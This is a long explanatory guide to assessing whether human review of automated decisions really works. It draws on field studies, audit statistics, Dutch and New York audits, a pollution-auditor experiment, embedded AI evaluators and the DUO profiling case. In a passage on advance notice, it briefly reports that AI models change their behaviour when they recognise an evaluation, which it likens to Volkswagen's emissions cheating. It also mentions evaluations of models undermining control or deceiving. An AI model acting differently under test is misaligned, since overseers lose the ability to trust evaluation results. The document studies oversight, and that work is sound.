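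Jorgensen and colleagues sorted the use cases by whether a person could affect the final output:

- In four, the AI's output was final.
- In four, the AI could act alone unless a check sent the case to a person.
- In five, a person had to approve the output.
- In seven, a person could use the output as part of a larger piece of work.

The benefits agency would count as "human-approved" whether its caseworkers took four minutes or 14 seconds, because the category depends on how the workflow is arranged. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify what practitioners told them, and they draw no conclusion about whether the oversight works. They also note that most organisations want to appear compliant. The researchers sent more than 80 invitations and recruited through personal networks, so organisations with weak controls may well have chosen not to take part. Fabric is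 best read as a careful record of work as imagined by people close to the system. An assessor could use the same method to prepare for a visit but would still need to make the visit.

### Older field studies of scores and dashboards

The best-known field studies of how professionals use algorithms predate today's language models and mostly covered dashboards and risk scores. Their figures are therefore out of date, but assessors still see the same behaviour.

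*Algorithms in practice* (2017), by the Stanford communication researcher Angèle Christin, compares newsrooms with criminal courts. According to Stanford University's *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, then gathered material on three courts in the United States and one in France, and interviewed people in both fields. Managers liked to call their organisations data-driven, but some writers avoided the software that tracked their readers, and many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores their courts had introduced. Christin called this gap decoupling. Staff dragged their feet, gamed the tools or criticised them openly.

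Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, studied how judges used a risk tool that Pennsylvania introduced for sentencing in July 2020. If the tool rates a defendant's risk of reconviction as low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on a form that the judge already receives, to prompt the judge to order a fuller report on the defendant. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the commission that developed the tool, and visited two courthouses. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. Another judge did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview.

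These are self-reports, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. But judges who agree to talk about a risk tool are probably more interested in it than most, so the true level of use may be even lower. The commission's data also showed no matching change in how often judges ordered reports. Outside auditors tested the tool's accuracy and fairness in 2019, before the launch, and projected its effects by assuming that every judge would follow it. A few interviews with judges might have cast doubt on that assumption.

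In Allegheny County, also in Pennsylvania, staff used their tool but did not always follow it. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and from August 2016 most cases came with a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that workers saw with those the model should have produced. Some high-scoring cases were flagged, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

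The difference was larger when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

A "mistaken" flag here means only that the model would not have flagged the case if it had received the right data. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, so 57% is not an error rate. The researchers worked from system records and did not observe the call workers. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. An assessor can check both conditions at the benefits agency, and could usefully include some caseworkers who have never decided applications without the model.

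### People who oversee language models

Field studies of people who oversee language models are still few and small. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course gave its 159 students an AI learning assistant they could chat with. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. One researcher observed the tutors' weekly meetings without taking part, and the team ran two workshops and four questionnaires.

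The tutors found the task repetitive and mentioned it less and less in their meetings over the term. They were unsure what to aim for. One noticed that the same thing had looked like a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Their most persistent complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the comments before using them, and the researchers used them to change the assistant only once, in week nine.

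Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, and eight tutors on one course can't represent all caseworkers. Still, the benefits agency's assessor could ask caseworkers what happens after they overturn a denial. If nobody mentions it again, some may decide that careful reading isn't worth the effort.

The study also shows how much answers can depend on the method of asking. In the second workshop, tutors spoke warmly of a new feature for sharing conversations, which seemed to make the work less solitary. In the questionnaires, all but one rated their sense of connection the same as before or lower. The researchers suggest that the feature made tutors more aware of what had been missing. An assessor who had used only one of the two methods would not have seen the discrepancy.

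Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks by themselves. Besides checking finished code, the developers restricted an agent beforehand, planned the work with it and monitored it as it ran. At the benefits agency, too, some useful checking might happen before anyone opens the review screen, for example when a clerk rejects an unreadable payslip.

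The developers aimed for what the researchers call "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Some found the agents' code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although code can pass its tests and still be broken. Other reviewers probably use similar shortcuts, such as relying on a model's confidence score, and an assessor should ask what they are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits. The study is better evidence that these shortcuts exist than of how common they are.

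### How far records and observation disagree

Some of the best comparisons between written records and observed behavior come from medicine. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues studied nine trainee emergency doctors during 180 patient visits. Observers noted each physical examination as it happened, and recorders in the room captured the conversation. The researchers compared the observations and recordings with the doctors' notes.

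Observation confirmed only 53.2% of the body-system examinations that the notes recorded and that an observer could have checked. For questions about symptoms, the figure was 38.5%. The researchers took the stock phrase "all other systems negative" to mean that the doctor had asked about all 14 systems. When they ignored the phrase, the figure for questions about symptoms rose to 54.2%.

The share of unconfirmed entries varied by type of examination. When patients came with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of the 55 abdominal or genital examinations in the notes, but 27 of the 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The notes were fairly reliable on the examination that mattered most but poor on extra entries, which US payment rules of the time rewarded. An assessor at the agency might likewise find that caseworkers do check earnings but tick "tenancy verified"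 out of habit, a difference that a single accuracy rate for the whole form would hide.

Unlike those notes, which doctors typed or approved themselves, an audit log is created automatically as people use the software. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022) compared such logs with observers' timings of 101 visits to nine doctors. For steps that involved the computer, the two sources differed by a minute or less on average. But the logs didn't record work done without clicks, which the researchers call "black holes". Of the black holes before a doctor logged in, the longest was the time already spent in the room, often talking to the patient. It averaged 2.6 minutes in the paper's table but 4.6 in its text.

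At the agency, time spent on printed files would also go unlogged, which could explain how a four-minute review left a 14-second record. But averages can hide wide variation. For doctors' log-ins, the difference between the observer's and the log's times had a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, so checking reviews that last seconds requires a more precise method than these observers used.

### Why three days may mislead

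*Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* describes observation as the gold standard for checking what audit logs mean. Observation's best-known weakness is the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people change their behaviour because someone is watching. Berdahl and colleagues tried to reduce it by telling the doctors that the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, without mentioning the accuracy of their notes. They revealed the real purpose afterwards, and three of the original 12 doctors withdrew their data, citing privacy. If those three had the least accurate notes, the published figures are too favourable.

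An assessor usually cannot hide the purpose of a visit, and the agency's caseworkers know what a good review should look like. They may read more carefully during a three-day visit without intending to deceive.

Managers can influence the result by choosing which office, week and staff the assessor observes. If a team leader picked the 12 caseworkers, the assessor has seen only people the team leader was willing to have observed. The agency might also send its difficult cases elsewhere that week, or bring in extra staff so that nobody has to rush.

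Interviews avoid some of this because staff can talk about other days, but their answers may come from the policy or, as with the agency's briefing sheet, from the compliance team. Even candid staff can misremember. In *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, participants estimated that they spent more time on records after hours than was logged, by an average of more than five hours. Some of the difference may come from email and other unlogged tasks that participants counted. Similarly, a caseworker who says "about five minutes a file" may be including the phone calls.

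Short visits also miss rare events. If caseworkers skip the review in one case in 100, an assessor who watches 180 randomly chosen files has a 16% chance of seeing no skipped review. If they skip it in one case in 500, the chance is 70%. It also wouldn't mean much if none of the 12 caseworkers overturned a denial in those three days. They overturned only 0.4% of denials in the logs, so there is about an even chance of seeing none in 180. These calculations treat the files as random draws, which can understate the chance of missing a failure, because reviews may fail mostly at the end of the month or when the system has been down all morning.

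### Better visits and better questions

The assessor can make behaviour harder to stage by agreeing on a period with the agency but not on a date. Returning several times also helps, since careful behaviour is tiring to keep up and people get used to an observer. Within each visit, the assessor should look at each day separately. If the median had been seven minutes on the first day and two on the third, the overall median of four would hide the drop.

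The assessor, not the team leader, should choose the caseworkers from the full staff list and the cases from the full queue. A random sample may contain mostly easy cases, so it makes sense to add some cases involving several jobs or a disputed tenancy.

In interviews, asking a caseworker to open the last denial they confirmed and show what they looked at works better than asking "How do you review a denial?", which tends to elicit a description of the policy. The case has a date and a log entry, so the assessor can check the answer. Asking "When did you last disagree with the model?" works the same way, and a long pause before the answer is also informative.

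Researchers can use system logs to check observations and to cover times when nobody was watching. For *Comparative evaluation of different medication safety measures for the emergency department*, an observer made six visits of about two hours to a resuscitation room, and the researchers checked these observations against system logs. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, observers followed doctors through a shift, and the researchers used logs to measure how long the doctors worked on records in the next 48 hours or until their next shift.

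At the benefits agency, the assessor could compare the logged times of the same 12 caseworkers on the three observed days and in the weeks before and after:

- If the log has about 14 seconds even for reviews that the assessor timed at four minutes, most of the work happens outside the interval that the log measures.
- If the log has four minutes on the observed days and 14 seconds on the others, the caseworkers probably changed their behaviour.
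- If these 12 take four minutes all year, they are unlike their colleagues, and the assessor should ask who chose them.

The comparison should use similar cases, because a week of unusually difficult applications would also lengthen the reviews. The assessor should also extract the logs for earlier weeks before the visit, so that nobody can say they picked a convenient period.

### Planted cases and their limits

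A planted test case measures part four of the agency's claim more directly than watching caseworkers does. The assessor writes an application from a fictitious person who clearly qualifies, attaches a recommendation to deny it, and puts it in the queue. If a caseworker confirms the denial, the review has missed a known error. Some planted cases should carry correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

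Planted errors must never reach real applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically run a randomised trial in which child-welfare workers saw wrong scores, since a child might come to harm. The same reasoning rules out attaching false recommendations to genuine housing applications, even if the assessor intends to correct them later, because the correction may fail or come after someone has lost a tenancy.

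Fictitious applications also need safeguards. The software has to block any letters or payments they would trigger, and at least one manager outside the review team has to know which cases they are. Afterwards, the agency has to remove them from its statistics and from any data that the vendor uses to train the model. There should be few enough of them that real applicants don't wait longer. The agency should tell staff in general terms that such tests take place, and it should not discipline anyone on the basis of a few results.

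Small numbers also make the test's result less precise. If caseworkers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. A simulation is safer and can include more cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may treat a hypothetical case differently from a real one. A caseworker who knows that every file is a test will probably look harder.

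Past faults also provide known errors, as the faulty scores did in Allegheny County. Suppose an update from the agency's vendor once made the system read weekly wages as monthly for two weeks. The assessor could find the wrong recommendations from that period and count how many the caseworkers overturned when no observer was there to influence them. Any wrong denials they missed would have affected real people, and the assessor would have to tell the agency at once so it could reopen those cases.

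## Findings of other assessors as evidence

The assessor is rarely the first person to check a control. In the invented case, the benefits agency's internal auditors examined the denial review six months earlier. They checked 25 files for a caseworker's sign-off and found one in every file. The agency's managers now offer the auditors' report as proof that a caseworker reviews every recommended denial.

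An audit finding records what someone else concluded from evidence that the assessor usually hasn't seen, so its weight depends on how that person worked. The auditors' question matters most. These auditors asked only whether each file had a sign-off, which a 14-second click is enough to produce, and independence and full access would not make up for so narrow a question. Their criteria matter too, since an auditor who accepts any user name in the reviewer field will pass files that a stricter colleague would fail. The assessor also needs to know what the auditors had access to, how they chose their sample, and whether a bad result could have harmed their own interests.

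### What different auditors set out to check

| Type of audit | Who usually chooses the auditor | Typical question | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation | Do the organisation's controls work as intended? | Whether the auditors could freely report bad news |
| Certification | The organisation, which also pays | Does the organisation's way of managing AI meet a published standard? | Whether a particular control worked on a particular day |
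| Legally required bias audit | The employer or the tool's vendor | Does the tool select some groups less often than others? | Whether the tool is accurate, and how it treats groups the law doesn't name |
| Public audit | The audit office, which picks its own subjects | Does a public body meet legal and other requirements? | Systems the office didn't pick, and changes since |

Internal auditors can report bad news more freely if they answer to a board committee rather than to the managers whose work they examine. The assessor can check whom they answer to on an organisation chart.

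A certifier asks a broader question, one more distant from daily work. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, concerns the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. An agency could meet it by having a sound procedure for noticing poor reviews, and still have many that nobody has noticed yet. A certificate also has a stated scope. If it covers the software team at head office, it has no bearing on the caseworkers.

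The bias audit that New York City requires for automated hiring tools covers much less than its name suggests. *Null Compliance* points out that it is only a disparate impact study, which compares how often the tool selects members of different groups. According to DLA Piper, these groups are defined by sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass, and so could one that picked candidates at random.

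Public audit offices have the strongest position, because the bodies they examine can't dismiss them. At first, though, these offices lacked a method. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, in the journal of INTOSAI, the international organisation of public audit offices, describes how few guidelines they had for judging whether a government used algorithms responsibly. The Dutch office wrote its own framework in 2021.

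### What 25 clean files can show

Suppose that a share *p* of all denials lack a sign-off. The chance that one randomly chosen file has a sign-off is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* files all have one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditors want to know how large *p* could be without making their clean sample a surprise. By convention, they count a result as surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. So they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for *p*:

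*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 files, 0.05^(1/25) is 0.887, which gives 11.3%. For 60 files, 0.05^(1/60) is 0.951, which gives 4.9%.

| Files checked, with no exceptions | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence | Equivalent among 10,000 denials |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 1,130 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 100 |

These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true rate may well be zero. Dividing 3 by the number of files is easier and gives nearly the same answers, 12% and 5%. For 25 files, "no exceptions" means the same as "no more than about one in nine", though it sounds much better. If caseworkers left out one sign-off in every 100, a sample of 25 would still show no exceptions 78% of the time. A single exception in the 25 files would have raised the upper limit to 17.6%.

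The formula assumes that the auditors drew their files at random from all the denials. In the invented case, the auditors' working papers show that they drew the files from the list of completed reviews. Skipped reviews aren't on that list, so the 11.3% doesn't apply to them, and checking 2,500 files from the same list wouldn't have helped.

The finding also adds little on sign-offs, since the log extract already has one for each of its 10,000 denials. The working papers show that the auditors took each sign-off from the reviewer field in the case system, which is also the source of the sign-offs in the log extract. The assessor can still return to the 25 files to answer a harder question, such as whether the proof of earnings supports the denial.

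### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's public audit office, assessed nine algorithms in use at nine government organisations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The auditors chose algorithms with a large effect on people or a high risk of irresponsible use, and looked for variety in type and field, so the results don't show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient.

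One of the nine algorithms closely resembles the invented agency's system. It processes applications for housing benefit, pays automatically when an application meets all the conditions, and otherwise passes the case to an official. It failed the audit because the benefits department's general IT controls (the basic controls over a computer system, such as who can access it) were not in order. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Poor IT controls are a real weakness, but they do not show that the algorithm made mistakes. Nor do they show that officials reviewed cases badly, and the audit did not answer that question.

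In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that the office that handles identity data had bought an algorithm for judging the quality of passport photographs without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what. The office could not check for itself whether the algorithm judged the photographs correctly. A partly automatic system for deciding whether people are medically fit to drive, however, met every requirement.

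The minister responsible for the police disputed the audit result for their Crime Anticipation System, which they used to forecast where and when incidents were likely. The auditors had found that nobody checked the system for bias. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the minister objected that the auditors had applied the EU's general data protection law, although a separate law governs police data. In the minister's view, nobody could predict what a test against the right law would have shown. This is a fair objection to the privacy score, but it doesn't obviously address the bias finding, since the checks were missing whichever law applied.

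The finding on bias is also easy to misread. The auditors established that the police weren't checking for bias, but not whether a check would have found any. According to earlier ministerial answers to the Tweede Kamer, the auditors had said they could not conclude whether the system's selection criteria were discriminatory without looking deeper into the algorithm themselves.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings, while the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The police kept using the system but stopped feeding it neighbourhood statistics, such as the spread of incomes, after 2022, so anyone who quoted the audit a year later was partly describing an older version. In February 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly dropped the system. In Tweede Kamer's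 *Vragen van het lid El Abassi* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the minister explained that the police had started a stricter review of their algorithms about 18 months earlier, that the system no longer met current norms, and that repairing it wasn't worth the effort. The 2022 audit may have contributed to this, but the minister didn't credit it.

A later Dutch audit covered more systems in less depth. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register. This audit was better evidence than the 2022 one of how many systems lacked a proper risk assessment, but weaker evidence about particular systems.

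### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

Two assessors in New York reviewed the same 32 companies' compliance with Local Law 144, a hiring law that requires employers to publish bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the companies, all of which had published an audit, and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper.

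Differences in criteria and method probably explain most of the gap. The city's reviewers had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" but didn't use it, and they didn't consult the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise they lacked. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) takes the gap as a sign that the city's review did not cover all of the law's requirements. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers posted the results. A reviewer who mainly checked that an audit was on the website would miss most of these.

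One case in 32 was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying, because a review like the city's would have found few violations whether or not they were. The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so they don't show that 53% of the companies broke the law. The city declined to investigate all of them fully and maintains that there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

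The Comptroller's auditors also tested the complaints process, on which the city mainly relied to find violations. The city had received very few complaints about hiring tools. The auditors phoned 311, the city's general hotline, and posed as people with such a complaint. 75% of the test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, so a later analyst of the complaints data would not have known about them.

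This method is good and inexpensive. The auditors knew exactly what they had put into the system, as an assessor does when planting test cases, so they could tell what it lost.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. An assessor should treat such an agreement as a promise and check whether it was kept. In a separate 2023 audit, the Comptroller examined the city's own use of AI, and City & State (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out that audit's recommendations by April 2026.

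### When the audited company pays

Many auditors are paid by the organisation they examine, which can hire someone more agreeable next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that measured the effect of changing this arrangement.

Plants there with a high potential for pollution had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that some auditors were not taking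 all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator randomly put about half of 473 plants under a different system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
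- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The engineers also visited some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and they placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems produced similar results. The same auditors seem to have reported more honestly when they had less to lose by doing so.

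The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions came at the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties from an accurate report.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. An important difference for AI is that nobody can repeat last March's interviews with caseworkers, whereas a second engineer can take another sample from the same chimney a fortnight later. The assessor can still backcheck files by picking five of the internal auditors' 25 at random and repeating the test on them.

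An assessor with many published bias audits could plot the impact ratios and see whether a suspicious number fall just above 0.8, much like the bunching below the limit. It is also always reasonable to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and what happened to the last auditor who reported a failure.

### What auditors are given to work with

Even an honest, competent auditor can reach a misleading result from bad data. Suppose a hiring tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.67. Before sending the data to the bias auditor, someone at the company removes 300 of the rejected women as "incomplete applications". The tool now appears to select 200 of 700 women, or 28.6%. The auditor's arithmetic is correct, but the published ratio of 0.95 is misleading. To catch this, the auditor would need the number of applications from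 another source, such as the system that sends acknowledgement emails.

Advance notice creates similar opportunities. The plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor would visit and could run their boilers more gently that day. If the benefits agency's staff had a week to produce the 25 files, they could have added any missing sign-offs, so the assessor should compare the sign-off dates with the date of the auditors' request. Sometimes the product itself behaves differently under test. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut their emissions during it. AI models can do something like this without being programmed to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

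An audit's narrow scope is easy to overlook, because the audit can still be accurate in every detail. Outside evaluators often tested only the finished AI model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks from the developer's own use of the model before release, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

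Some auditors mainly read what the organisation has written about itself, so their reports may only repeat the documents they are supposed to test. Such a review can still produce an unwelcome finding. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, using an unredacted version of the report, a draft of the company's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the conclusion of that part unsupported. However, it is much harder for a reviewer to discover a fact that the company left out of every document and answer than to notice a flawed argument.

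An auditor's report may contain fabricated material too. Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, reviewed the computer system that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the review and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version, published that October, disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The firm agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

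The review's findings may still be sound despite its invented references. The review was critical of the system, so the errors don't look like an attempt to please the client, and a defect that reviewers found by examining the software doesn't depend on a footnote. But a reader can't easily tell which findings came from examining the software. A conclusion that stays the same after its cited source turns out not to exist can't have come from that source. One invented reference is a good reason to look up the rest, and an assessor can look up ten in perhaps an hour.

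### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside auditors are typically the most independent assessors but have the least access. In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers tried to reduce this trade-off by letting outside evaluators work on their premises.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, the evaluators see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent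 chez Anthropic* (2026), although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control. Alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

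OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not fulfil the promise.

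The scope of these evaluations matters to anyone who later relies on the reports, much as it matters which list the benefits agency's auditors drew their files from. "We found no sign of deception" means little unless the reader knows where the evaluators could look. Apollo Research therefore insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This right may be more useful to a reader than giving the evaluators access to a few more internal tools.

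Redactions are less of a problem if the evaluators state whether the missing material affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But companies could withdraw from that exercise without public notice, and if those with the most to hide did so, the published results would make the industry look better than it is.

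Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This removes one conflict of interest, but the companies still choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. They also have few evaluators to choose from. METR works inside both companies, so any favourable conclusions it reached about them would depend on the same methods.

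## Complaints, appeals and the accounts of affected people

In the invented case, the benefits agency's internal auditors never spoke to anyone it had refused. The agency sent 9,960 denial letters in the period under assessment. 600 recipients appealed, and an appeals panel overturned 270 of the denials.

The agency's managers point out that 94% of refused applicants accepted the decision. A tenants' group replies that nearly half of all appeals succeed. Both calculations are correct, but neither figure shows how many refusals were wrong.

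### What affected people can know

A complaint is a report that something went wrong. An appeal is a request for someone with the power to change a decision to reconsider it, so it also produces a second judgment of the same case. This makes appeals especially useful for assessing part four of the agency's claim, that the review catches errors. Interviews and surveys can reach people who neither complained nor appealed, if the assessor looks for them.

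Unions, advocacy groups and lawyers see many cases and can notice patterns that no single applicant could. A refused applicant may know that the agency got one income figure wrong, while a tenants' group with 40 such clients may realise that all 40 are paid weekly. Whistleblowers know the work from the inside and often bring documents, which the assessor has to test like any others. All these people may have motives of their own. An advocacy group needs striking cases for its campaigns, and a whistleblower may have fallen out with a manager. Their reports are still worth considering, but the assessor should check them with these motives in mind.

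Sometimes only the affected people can report a harm, because nobody planned to measure it. The agency's case system has a field for the date of a denial but none for an eviction that follows. Affected people can also tell the assessor whether a right of appeal works in practice. Suppose the appeal form requires a reference number that appears only in the applicant's online account, and the agency closes the account when it denies the application. The policy would still describe the right of appeal correctly, and an assessor could mistake the low number of appeals for satisfaction. Anyone who had tried to appeal could explain why so few people did.

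### How lawyers noticed a pattern at DUO

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. The difference was about €2,000 a year, and some students claimed the larger grant while living at home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe how DUO looked for these students from 2012 to 2023. A simple rule, with no machine learning, gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. DUO's staff then chose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited those students' addresses and sometimes questioned the neighbours.

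Lawyers who defended students against DUO told journalists that their clients nearly always had a migration background. The journalists asked 70 such lawyers how many cases they had handled and how many of those involved a client with a migration background. According to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background*, 32 lawyers shared figures on 376 cases, and the client had a migration background in 367 of them (98%).

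The survey had weaknesses. The lawyers judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, and those who had noticed a pattern may have been keener to answer. Their cases made up about a quarter of the 1,463 lawsuits over the grant in the previous decade. If every other claimant had been of Dutch origin, the share with a migration background would have been only 25%, which would be unremarkable. That assumption is far-fetched, but the survey alone couldn't disprove it. The survey results were still more than enough to justify a proper investigation.

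DUO replied that it didn't record students' cultural backgrounds and so could not be treating them differently on that basis. That doesn't follow, because a neutral-looking rule can affect groups differently, and an agency without the data is unlikely to notice. DUO also said that it had received no complaints about this. But Hofland's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that two lawyers had raised their suspicions with DUO in 2020 and 2021. A student had also filed an official complaint in 2021, alleging that inspectors had told his aunt they often saw fraud among people with her background.

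The accounting firm PwC later investigated for the education ministry and found that the problem had been known since 2010, when DUO's staff mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that DUO did not change the model or investigate it further in response.

### Testing the lawyers' suspicion

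Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had the data on origin that DUO lacked. It supplied figures for groups of students, without identifying individuals, and a Dutch nonprofit used them to compare who was left at each stage of the process. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these figures for 2014, the last year in which students at every level could receive the grant:

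| Group in 2014 | Number of students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| All grant holders | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Students with a high risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| High-risk students whom staff selected for a check | 2,400 | 73.9% |
| Students DUO found to be misusing the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Students who objected to such a finding | 1,290 | 85.2% |

(The last row covers objections from the whole of 2014, while the others cover only students who held the grant on 1 February. That is how there can be more objections than findings.)

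Students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score. DUO staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and 5.5 times as often even among students with high scores, so the staff's choices made the bias worse. These students were also three times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudiced individuals were responsible for the bias, but it did not investigate how the bias arose. The work instructions may have contributed. They excluded student houses from visits, while living with relatives was a ground for a visit. A student living with an aunt was therefore more exposed to a visit than one in a student house.

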